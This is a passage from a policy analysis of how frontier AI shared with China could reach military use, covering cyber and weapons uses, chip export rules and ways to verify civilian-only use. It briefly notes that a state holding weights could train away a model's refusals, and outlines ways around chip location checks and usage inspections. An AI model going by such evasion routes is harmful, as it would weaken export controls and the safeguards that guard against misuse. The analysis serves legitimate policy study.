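Many of the firms in CSET's data advertise products for both civilian and military customers. A model shared with a Chinese software company for civilian purposes could therefore reach the PLA through the company's ordinary business. Less is known about the developers of China's strongest models. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

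### The same models in both markets

American forces also use commercial models. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it opened GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with a government version of Google's Gemini. Anthropic has offered national security agencies versions of Claude that refuse less often when handling classified material. The Pentagon later fell out with Anthropic over its limits on military use.

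These arrangements are public, but no one has published a measurement of what officers gained from them. They do show that a product built for offices and programmers can serve a defence ministry with modest changes. PLA researchers have also drawn on the American experience. In May 2024, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science published an analysis of how the Pentagon was testing generative AI, including for open-source intelligence.

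Chinese models are also used in both markets. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy. They compared PLA purchasing records with documents from American companies that use some of the same model families. Both chairmen are Republicans who want a cheap American alternative to these models, so they had a political reason to stress the overlap, but they had no need to exaggerate it because anyone can download open weights.

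### Weapons

A drone following a vehicle has to recognise it many times a second, on battery power and perhaps with its radio jammed. A small vision model trained on pictures of such vehicles can do this, but a frontier model needs a rack of servers and often takes seconds to answer.

Most of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues found were for detecting, identifying and tracking targets, often by combining camera and radar data. Many were for tools to detect submarines by sound. A language model would contribute little to these tasks. For submarine detection, the PLA most needs recordings of foreign submarines, which a chatbot supplier doesn't have.

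Some Chinese developers are using language models in unmanned systems. In February 2025, Norinco presented a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that it said could support combat troops on its own at 50 kilometres per hour. Beihang University, known for military aviation research, applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions against small drones and light aircraft. Reuters could not establish whether all the products it reviewed had been built. If these systems work, the language model probably handles instructions and planning, while smaller programs steer and recognise objects.

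Some of the claims about DeepSeek in these systems are unreliable. One Chinese paper argues that DeepSeek can run on drones because it is about an eighth the size of GPT-4, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. According to Cheung and Lau's summary, researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy wrote that R1 was too big for small unmanned platforms, and that DeepSeek's V3 model was more compact but weaker at reasoning and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. R1 and V3 are the same size, with 671 billion weights each, and neither would fit on a small drone. The researchers may have been thinking of smaller models distilled from them.

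A shared frontier model would contribute to weapons mainly by helping the engineers who build them. It could write software for a vision system, label its training images, or be distilled into a model small enough to run on a drone. Engineers would still have to collect the images and test the drone, so a stronger model would take months or longer to make a difference in the field.

Very little is public about using AI models to design weapons. An engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek, and praised its potential for aircraft research. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American export rules restrict, to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. Such modeling can help hide aircraft from radar and heat-seeking missiles,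 or help detect those aircraft. DeepSeek-70B is probably the model DeepSeek made by training Llama, an American model from Meta, on R1's answers.

Neither example shows whether a model improved a design. The lack of published results is only weak evidence that the gain is small, because a ministry would keep a success secret.

There is more evidence on biological weapons, though it mostly concerns novices. In a randomised trial, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people without laboratory experience a series of tasks like those needed to build a virus from its genetic code. Some could use language models, and the others had only the internet. About four people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), against about five without (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate.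 It also used models from mid-2025, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

Anthropic has two thresholds for how much its models could help with chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic protects its strongest models as if they had reached CB-1. In the June 2026 safety report for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

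A state weapons programme would be such an actor. It already employs trained biologists, so a supplier can learn little from the trial and CB-1 about how much the programme would gain, and CB-2 is more relevant. Anthropic's judgement is a company's view of its own product, and it covers the model as Anthropic tested it. A state that received the weights could train away the refusals and tune the model on its own research. An infectious weapon might still have little military value, because it can spread to the attacker's own population.

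### The uses in order of convertibility

The list runs from the most convertible use to the least.

1. Cyber operations. The model's output is itself the tool, and tests by both governments and companies show that it can work.
2. Open-source intelligence. An ordinary model can translate and summarise with almost no adaptation, and analysts can check its output against the source. Much of the benefit is in saved labour, which is worth less than a new ability.
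3. Influence operations. A model can produce convincing text as fast as it can summarise a report. The military effect is uncertain, because the operators still have to reach an audience and change what it believes.
4. Command. Installing a model on a headquarters network is quick, but its advice is only as good as the reports it receives, and officers have to check it. The main public claim about its speed is unverified.
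5. Targeting and autonomy. The frontier model helps to build the system but usually isn't the part that flies. The recipient also needs sensor data that the supplier can't provide.
6. Weapons design, including biological weapons. Testing and production take years, and almost nothing is public about how much models help. This is the least certain place in the ranking, since a model that found a new way to track submarines would matter more than any amount of faster translation.

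The uses that benefit most could be different for a country that already has strong models, because a better model would help it most with tasks its own models still fail, such as writing a difficult exploit or solving a hard engineering problem.

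## What does a military need besides the model?

To use a model, a military needs things the supplier doesn't provide, including sensors, records, chips and officers willing to change how they work. Several scholars argue from history that armed forces acquire such things slowly. If they are right, a rival would need years to turn shared AI into military power, and the supplier would have time to rearm.

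### Why stolen designs are not enough

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that complexity has made American weapons hard for China to copy, despite foreign investment, trade and large-scale cyber espionage. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two components might interfere with each other, and multiplying the number of parts by a thousand multiplies the number of pairs by about a million. Engineers learn to solve these problems through experience and write down little of what they learn, so a spy can't get most of that knowledge by stealing blueprints.

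Two cases support their argument. Imperial Germany quickly caught up with Britain's Dreadnought battleships before the First World War, while China has struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite having access to far more foreign technology. In Gady's interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), Mauro Gilli said that China had worked on jet fighter engines since the 1980s and had invested more than $20 billion over the preceding decade. Yet its most advanced engines, he said, still exploded in ground tests, and its engineers couldn't work out why. China's engines may well have improved since then.

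Gilli and Gilli's argument applies well to training know-how, because much of that is also unwritten experience, but poorly to weights. Someone who steals an aircraft's blueprints still has to build the aircraft, while a copied set of weights is already the finished product and performs exactly like the original. The difficulties that Gilli and Gilli describe return only when engineers connect the model to a radar, a missile or a headquarters network.

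### Armies that change slowly

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that a state adopting a military innovation needs money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. Money is unlikely to hold China back, since most of the PLA's published AI contracts have been small. The organisation may be a bigger obstacle. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, doubts that the PLA has enough technically skilled staff, and suggests that its centralised decision-making may keep it from making full use of systems that help officers decide.

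Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, use the history of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces late, through many modest improvements, and partly by making the whole economy more productive. Such technologies keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and depend on many other inventions to reach their potential. Industrial generators appeared in the 1870s, but American manufacturing didn't feel their full effect until the 1920s. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around them.

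Armed forces were slow to adopt radio. The US Navy could have used it from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Germany didn't equip its air force with a complete set of radios until 1938.

Ding and Dafoe also argue that the armies that gain most can draw on a strong civilian industry. In 1904 the Russian military was the first to jam an enemy's radio in war. But Russia's electrical industry was weak and relied on imported parts. Ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones, and the Germans knew Russian marching orders in detail and took 100,000 prisoners. To check whether Russia was simply behind in everything, Ding and Dafoe compare submarines, which need a narrower set of skills, and find that Russia stayed much closer to Britain there. A comparison of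 two countries and two technologies can't rule out every other explanation, and Ding and Dafoe concede that a single case is a limited basis for general claims.

AI's largest military effects will probably arrive before the 2050s, which is around when they could come if AI followed electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s. Armies had to install generators and wiring before they could use electricity, whereas a model can run on existing computers and networks. Ding and Dafoe themselves mention evidence that economies now adopt such technologies faster. Even if the overall transformation is slow, some important uses can come early. By 1918, less than two decades after the British fleet first carried radio, intercepted radio messages had done more than any other single factor to defeat Germany's submarines, according to one assessment that Ding and Dafoe cite.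 Cyber operations could be a similarly early use of AI.

The theory is reassuring about a rival with little AI industry of its own. But China has a large one, and many of its firms already sell to the PLA, so it is in a much better position than Russia was in 1914.

### Data and judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues that AI makes statistical prediction cheap and so raises the value of whatever prediction depends on. A Georgia Tech summary divides a decision into data about the situation, a prediction from that data, a judgement about which action best serves one's goals, and the action itself.

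Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance that a ship on the radar is an enemy warship. If the captain thinks sinking a ferry would be 20 times as bad as letting a warship escape, firing makes sense only when the chance is above 20/21, or about 95%, so the captain should hold fire. If the radar data are good enough, a better model might change the estimate to 99% or 10%, but it can't establish that 20 is the right number.

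Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before ChatGPT was released. Today's models also draft plans and generate arguments about priorities, so the line between prediction and judgement is less clear than it was. An army could let the model set the number, but the number would reflect the model's training and instructions, and commanders might discover only in battle that they disagreed with it.

Chinese writers on military AI have similar worries. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI published between 2020 and 2022, and examines 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA staff wrote 20 of these, and most of the rest came from the defence industry and civilian universities. Most of the writers thought the United States was ahead. The left-hand column lists their main complaints, and the right-hand column is an estimate of how much a stronger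 language model would help.

| Obstacle that Chinese authors report | Would a stronger language model help? |
|---|---|
| Units keep some data on paper and seldom digitise it | Yes, reading and sorting documents is one of the things these models do best |
| China has not fought a war for over four decades, and its exercises are smaller and less intense than combat | A little, by generating simulated battles that nobody could check against a real one |
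| Chinese sensors are worse than the best foreign ones, and underwater sensors are particularly weak | No |
| Drones and other equipment often can't send their data to a processing centre in real time | A little, if a small model on board sent a summary instead of the video |
| Equipment and data follow few common standards | Partly, by translating between formats |
| Tests of AI systems are expensive and lack agreed methods | Partly, by writing test software, though the army would still have to run the trials |

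The articles predate today's models, so the first complaint may already matter less. Bresnick warns that many of the authors lack access to secret programmes. Some also have commercial interests. The vice chairman of a sensor industry association, for instance, complained about Chinese sensors and called for the state to fund companies that develop better ones. But criticising the PLA in print can damage a career in China, so the authors may have played down some problems. Bresnick notes that American forces appear to face several of the same difficulties, especially with data, secure networks and trust in AI systems. The lack of combat data is more specific to China, and a foreign supplier of language models could do little about it.

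### Chips

A military that receives a model's weights also needs chips to run them. At one byte per weight, a model with three trillion weights takes up about 3,000 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 38 Nvidia H100s, American-designed AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. The sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in May 2025 could have run several copies of DeepSeek-70B, but they couldn't have held one copy of a three-trillion-weight model.

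McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In July 2024, one unit asked to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, enough to run 1,000 processor cores for about fourteen months, and required the supplier to be able to offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. In July 2025, another request was for a server with Nvidia H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". The requests don't show that the hardware was delivered, and McFaul and Bresnick say they can't judge the scale of use. Many other tenders require Chinese technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the PLA can't rely on American chips for security reasons.

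Even if Huang is right about the PLA's own computers, American chips still help the PLA indirectly. It buys models from Chinese companies, which trained many of them, including DeepSeek's, on American-designed chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, argues that power can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips and memory.

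The newest American restriction targets this civilian route. Chinese developers can't freely import Nvidia's best chips, so some of them rent computing power in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required licences for such rentals above the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that the department issued guidance on 1 December giving some existing providers until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. The department will consider requests case by case, so the rule could prove strict or fairly loose.

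Two Chinese developers expect delays, unnamed people told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, in November. The release slipped, and one source said the rule could push it into early 2027 or later. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. If it loses that access completely, it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027.

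The rule had been in force for about a week when Reuters published its report, so it can't have caused much of the delay so far. One source attributed Z.AI's delay partly to American companies' defences against distillation. The rule's effects are forecasts, and Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cut-off. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week, and claims it matches models three or four times its size.

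Specialists told Lin that the effects would differ between companies and over time. Kyle Chan expects defences against distillation to matter sooner because they affect the later training that refines an existing model, while limits on computing power affect the large initial training runs behind flagship models. Paul Triolo said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while others, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, have been working with Huawei to use its Ascend chips. He called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the American lead to widen in the near term, though China's industry may become harder to disrupt later.

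A shortage of chips makes shared AI more valuable to China. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, and a country that receives the weights can skip the training. With hosted access, it doesn't even need the chips to run the model. A government that restricted China's access to chips and then shared its newest model would therefore partly undo its own restriction.

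### What a newer model would add

A rival gains from a shared model only as far as that model is better than the best one it already has. Qian notes that Chinese models have consistently been months behind American ones on general benchmarks. On cyber tasks, AISI found that recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a model four months ahead could handle cyber tasks 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead could handle tasks 2.8 times as long.

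That advantage shrinks as the rival's own models improve. Suppose the supplier hands over its newest weights once and the rival's developers keep their usual pace. If the rival is four months behind, its own models will match the shared one in four months. A foreign model may also take longer to put into service than a domestic one, because the army would want to search it for hidden flaws and train away its refusals. The table shows how many months of advantage would remain.

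| How far behind the rival is | No extra preparation | Two extra months | Six extra months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 months | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 12 months | 12 | 10 | 6 |

The last row shows what a successful chip restriction might produce. A wider lead makes shared weights more valuable. A supplier can reduce the gain by sharing an older model, as Justen suggests. If generations are six months apart, a model one generation old would give a rival seven months behind only one month of advantage, and a rival four months behind would gain nothing.

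In a slow organisation, the advantage might be gone before the model reached its users. The PLA may not be that slow, since some of its buyers already ask for systems that can switch between Chinese models. A unit that has digitised its records, bought its servers and trained its staff could start using a better model within weeks. The slow work described by Horowitz and by Ding and Dafoe therefore delays the first model much more than later ones.

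The weights could also keep some of their value after the rival's own models had caught up, because its developers could have trained those models on the shared model's outputs. Nobody can limit the questions a recipient asks a model running on its own computers. Defences against this kind of training, known as distillation, have reportedly slowed both Z.AI and Moonshot, so distilling the shared model might help China more than any direct military use of it. The developers would still need chips for their own training runs.

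Know-how lasts longer because it carries over to every later model. If the new rule halved a Chinese company's computing power, a training method that needed half as much computing would make up for the loss. But Andrea Gilli told Gady that experience in building weapons fades quickly if people stop using it. A company that trains a new model every six months is unlikely to have that problem.

At present, little of this experience returns to China. Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese companies offer roughly an eighth of what American ones pay and have fewer chips for experiments. An official programme of staff exchanges could give Chinese companies access to experience they have found hard to hire.

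### Can the model do the slow work itself?

The best reply to these arguments for slow conversion is that much of the slow work is software, which models can write. Gilli and Gilli themselves say that software engineering causes most of the delays and problems in advanced weapons. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code on board, the F-22 had 1.7 million by 2006, and the F-35 had 5.6 million by 2015. If models can write, connect and repair such code, the history of earlier weapons may be a poor guide to the speed of conversion. Horowitz wrote in a 2018 article that commercially driven AI might spread quickly to many armed forces, or might prove harder to adapt than people expected, which would favour the powers that moved first.

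Some of the work of converting AI to military use has already become faster. The EdgeRunner team, for example, used other models to write its training examples. Models can also read records in inconsistent formats, so an army may no longer need to agree on common standards before it begins. Having the weights is a further advantage over hosted access, because the army could use the model to adapt secret software inside its own closed network.

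Faster coding does less for projects that also involve hardware. Suppose software takes up 60% of the time needed to build a weapon, and models make that part five times faster. The project then takes 52% as long as before, and would still take 40% as long if the software took no time. Developers also have to remove errors from the finished code. In War on the Rocks, an American defence website, Gilli and Gilli gave 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as an example of a relatively small error rate. At that rate, the F-35's code would contain about 33,000 defects. A model can find many of them by reading the code, but some appear only when the software runs with a real engine or radar.

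Anthropic's search for software flaws is a useful test because it involved almost no hardware. At least at first, Mythos Preview found flaws much faster than people could confirm and patch them. Computers had a similar history, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The evidence suggests that models can greatly speed up work that a small team controls from start to finish, such as writing an exploit or tuning a chatbot, but will help less when many organisations have to act on the results.

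A model that can write code does not remove other bottlenecks. Z.AI and Moonshot build capable models and presumably use them for coding, but they are still short of chips. In a PLA weapons project, once the code was written, most of the remaining time would go to building and testing, and Chinese authors already regard testing as one of the PLA's weak points.

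## Can an outsider tell civilian from military use?

A supplier that shares AI on civilian-only terms needs a way to check whether the recipient follows them. It can monitor traffic to a hosted model, but once the weights are abroad it depends on what its intelligence agencies and inspectors can see. States have faced the same difficulty in arms control when they tried to limit a weapon without giving up similar civilian products.

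Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so being dual use doesn't by itself explain which arms control agreements succeed. They look at two properties instead. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more an inspection would reveal.

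### What makes a technology hard to check

Distinguishability depends on four features:

- Physical features. Warships have heavy guns and armour that cargo ships lack, but a germ in a vaccine laboratory may be the same germ that goes into a weapon.
- Development path. Some military products need their own equipment and methods, while others come off the same production line as civilian ones.
- Deployment pattern. In the 1970s, American and Soviet space rockets stood on open launch pads at well-known sites, and nuclear missiles sat in underground silos at isolated ranges.
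- Speed of conversion. If a state needs a year to turn a civilian product into a weapon, its rivals have a year to notice.

When civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, a state needs more information to catch a cheat, so it must spy more or ask for more intrusive inspections. The more integrated a technology is with other industries, the more those inspections reveal about the inspected country's other capabilities. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones also sees how many drones the country could build in a war and how its best commercial batteries work. Nuclear plants do few things and stand apart from other industries, so an inspector there learns little about a country's tanks or ships.

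Vaynman and Volpe tested this on every technology they could identify as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, 24 in all. Some changed character over time, so the test covered 29 episodes.

| Type of technology | Episodes | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites | Agreements, some without any inspections |
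| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements with narrow bans or intrusive inspections, but none on early rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, checked by each side's own intelligence or by restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

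Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone", because an agreement needs intrusive inspections that neither side can safely allow. The one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has major verification problems.

Vaynman and Volpe's best evidence is the history of rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the space rockets had grown larger and the missiles had moved into silos. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides signed limits. There were other changes too, including better spy satellites and rough nuclear parity. But in a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts attributed their clearer picture of the Soviet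 programme to the differences between the space rockets and the missiles, which supports Vaynman and Volpe's account.

Civilian and military uses were harder to tell apart in space. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. By then a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and the Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. A 1984 report to Congress concluded that inspections would expose too much about American military and civilian satellites. This evidence is weaker, because the Reagan administration was developing its own anti-satellite weapon and space-based missile defences at the time, which gave it reasons to reject a ban even if it could have verified one.

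### From weapons to AI

Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control AI "will face insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code. They also expect states to refuse access to that code because it would reveal too much about their other uses of AI.

Vaynman and Volpe's cases don't test this prediction directly. They left out technologies that only form part of a weapon, such as microprocessors, or that help weapons work better, such as electricity, as well as manufacturing methods and support functions such as communications. A general-purpose model is more like these than like a warship, although an attack program that the model writes would count as a cyber weapon. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that including the excluded technologies would have put many more cases in the dead zone, but they thought those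 cases would prove little because states had seldom wanted to limit such things.

Checking how shared AI is used could also be easier in some ways than verifying arms control. The supplier chooses what it hands over, so it can pick something easier to check, such as a weather model that runs at one institute. The recipient also has a reason to accept inspectors, because it gets something in return. Many countries accepted inspections under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly for that reason.

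### Weights, training runs and data centres

The four features give little help with most of what a supplier of frontier AI could share.

| Feature | Weights | Training run | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical features | A file of numbers, the same size before and after military tuning | Heavy use of power, whatever the model is for | A large building, visible from space, with chips that serve either purpose |
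| Development path | Shared until fine-tuning | Shared until military data goes in | Shared throughout |
| Deployment pattern | A copy on a secret network would be revealing, but outsiders can't see it | A military site is a clue, but an army can hire a company | A military base is a clue, a commercial cloud is not |
| Speed of conversion | Immediate for a new user, days to months for tuning | As long as it takes to change the data | As long as it takes to load another model |

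A supplier that shared a model's weights would have one advantage over an ordinary inspector, because it could compare a copy with the original. Software can compute a short fingerprint of a file, and changing any number in the file changes the fingerprint. If the fingerprint of the copy on a hospital's server matched the original's, the supplier would know that nobody had tuned that copy. But an army can do a good deal with an untuned model, and a matching copy in a hospital doesn't rule out another copy at a military headquarters.

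In *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, applied Vaynman and Volpe's idea to each stage of a model's life. Hickey rates distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power, medium for software and high for military hardware. Civilian and military development therefore look alike until the late stages. The huge collections of text used in the first stage of training reveal almost nothing about a model's purpose, while the smaller set used for fine-tuning reveals much more. Once a model is guiding an interceptor missile, the hardware makes its military use obvious.

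A narrow military system can reassure a rival. Hickey writes that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy the Aegis missile defence system in the Black Sea, since it would have been little use against Russian missiles. A more general model might learn to track missiles its designers hadn't planned for, which would make the system less reassuring, though the interceptor's range would still limit what it could hit.

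Checks at the late stages give the clearest evidence but are the hardest to arrange. An army would keep its fine-tuning data secret. Hickey thinks inspections of data centres need more development before anyone can judge whether they would work. Inspecting weapons is hard because the owner can change the software after the inspector leaves. Hickey therefore prefers limits on weapon platforms to limits on models. That could help with armed drones, but not with cyber operations or intelligence analysis, which don't depend on a weapon platform.

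Hickey also proposed a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", under which states would test each other's models. It is named after an agreement that let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The tests would measure what a model can do, but a good general model would do well on both military and civilian tasks, and observers could not tell from its score who was using it. Hickey expected the choice of chips to give observers some guidance, because equipment in the field needs durable chips more than fast ones. The PLA's requests for Nvidia's data-centre chips suggest that this clue is weak for work done at headquarters and in laboratories, as Hickey partly anticipated.

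### What nuclear inspectors count

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since one plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses two sets of numbers to manage this. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state could make a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The conversion time is how long the state would need to turn that material into metal parts for a weapon.

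| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | IAEA's goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | within 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | within 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | within 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | within 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, the target time for detection is longer than the time needed to convert them into weapon parts, so the system does not guarantee a warning before the parts exist. It mainly deters cheating by making potential cheats expect to be caught.

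The IAEA's method is to account for nuclear material. If someone takes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store, the store has 8 kilograms less. Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original where it was, so an inspector would find nothing missing. Several proposals for AI would therefore count chips instead, since a chip can only be in one place.

How many chips would be significant depends on what the rival wants to do with them. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. An H100 working at about 40% of its top speed does around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run of that size would take 100,000 H100s a month. Holding one copy of a three-trillion-weight model in memory takes only 38 H100s.

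Suppose an army only tunes an existing 70-billion-weight model on 1.6 million examples, as many as the EdgeRunner team used, with about 1,000 tokens in each. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or about 7 × 10²⁰ operations in total. The sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in 2025 could finish in a little over a day. An inspector who accounted for 99.9% of the computing in one run of 10²⁶ operations could still have missed enough computing for about 150 such projects.

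The American limit on remote rentals, about 750 H100s, has the same gap. With that many chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years, but the tuning job would take about 40 minutes. Nuclear accounting has a milder version of this problem. At a plant that separated 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, measuring to within 1% would leave an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

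Conversion time is an even worse fit. A three-trillion-weight model takes about 40 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and a soldier can start using an existing copy as soon as he gets a password. An inspector visiting once a month could notice that a company had moved thousands of chips into a new training run, but would have little chance of noticing that a ministry's chatbot had begun answering questions for the navy. Detecting that change would take continuous monitoring.

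### The inspector's dilemma

Opening a model's logs, which record what users asked and what the model answered, is the obvious way to prove civilian use, but it would also expose confidential information. A hospital's logs contain patients' records, a bank's contain details of its customers' finances, and a ministry's contain policies it hasn't announced. Training logs are more sensitive for the developer, because they record methods it keeps from competitors. Inspectors from a rival country could pass all of this information to their government.

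In 1967, West German officials feared that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. They had no similar fear about their wider armed forces, and they saw that inspections could reassure the Soviets that West Germany was not building a bomb. West Germany had to open only its nuclear industry to inspectors. Inspecting a Chinese data centre that served the public might expose a dozen industries at once, and inspecting an American one would too if the inspections were reciprocal.

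Chemical weapons are a more encouraging precedent. Although the chemical industry supplies much of the economy, governments agreed to inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, with limits that companies had sought to protect their trade secrets. But chemical weapons had only a small place in most armed forces, so inspecting factories revealed little about other weapons. Inspections would reveal more about armed forces that use AI for intelligence, logistics and cyber operations.

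Full disclosure might not let an outsider tell military from civilian use, because military requests can look civilian, as they probably did in the PLA's code-description project. Suppose a data centre handles 10 million requests a day, 100 of them military, and a filter correctly sorts 99% of each kind. It would flag 99 military requests and about 100,000 civilian ones. Looking for patterns over several weeks would help, because a headquarters that relied on the model would keep sending similar requests. But a careful user could spread them over many accounts, and the operator could keep the most sensitive work on a machine that inspectors never saw.

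### Finding the chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, divides checks on exported chips into three kinds, which cover where a chip is, who has acquired or gained access to it, and whether anyone is using it for a prohibited purpose. Location checks are the most developed.

The leading method of verifying a chip's location measures delay. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs the reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal faster. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, assessed the ways to verify location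 and found that delay checks and physical inspections work best. It found that delay checks are more cost-effective, and that combining them with a few inspections would probably be the most effective approach.

The method is vulnerable to an adversary who has the chip in hand. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that the adversary might extract the secret key, and then a computer in one country could respond in place of a chip in another. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. This re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

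Politics may be a bigger obstacle. Nvidia has built a version of the delay check as optional software for its customers, which it had demonstrated privately but not released when TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* was published. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether such features could give the United States a way into secure systems, and Nvidia denies that they could. A recipient could refuse the check on those grounds even if it had nothing to hide.

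Supporters of an American bill that would require location checks on chips, including the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, answer fears about spying by saying the software could not show which models the chips were training or what data they were processing. For the same reason, such checks can't enforce civilian-only terms. A chip may work for a bank in the morning and an air force laboratory in the afternoon without leaving its Shanghai office block.

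Checking the buyer only partly fills this gap. The American nonprofit C4ADS traced 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that reached China through purchases by universities and research institutes over about half a year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, some of the buyers had ties to China's defence and intelligence sectors. If all 56 chips were comparable to the H100, together they could hold a copy of a three-trillion-weight model.

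The location of a rented chip doesn't show where its user is. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, an interview about the new American rule on rentals, estimates that rented chips abroad have supplied two-fifths of China's AI computing power. It also raises the possibility that renters will switch from data centres in Malaysia to ones near Washington, which the rule may not cover. The chips they rented there would pass a location check even though their users were in China.

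Outsiders can sometimes learn what type of chip was used for a model without anyone's cooperation. The researcher Will Depue found that a trained model can keep traces of the random numbers that filled its weights before training, and that these numbers depend on the type of chip that generated them. Fakti.bg's *AI's “DNA” reveals China's secrets* reports that Depue linked six models from four Chinese companies to Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, and that the method gave the right answer for 24 models whose hardware was already public. The method works on published weights and identifies only the type of chip that generated the starting numbers. A developer who knew about it could probably generate them on a different chip.

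### Checking the computation

Researchers have proposed several ways to check what chips are doing without exposing everything to a rival.

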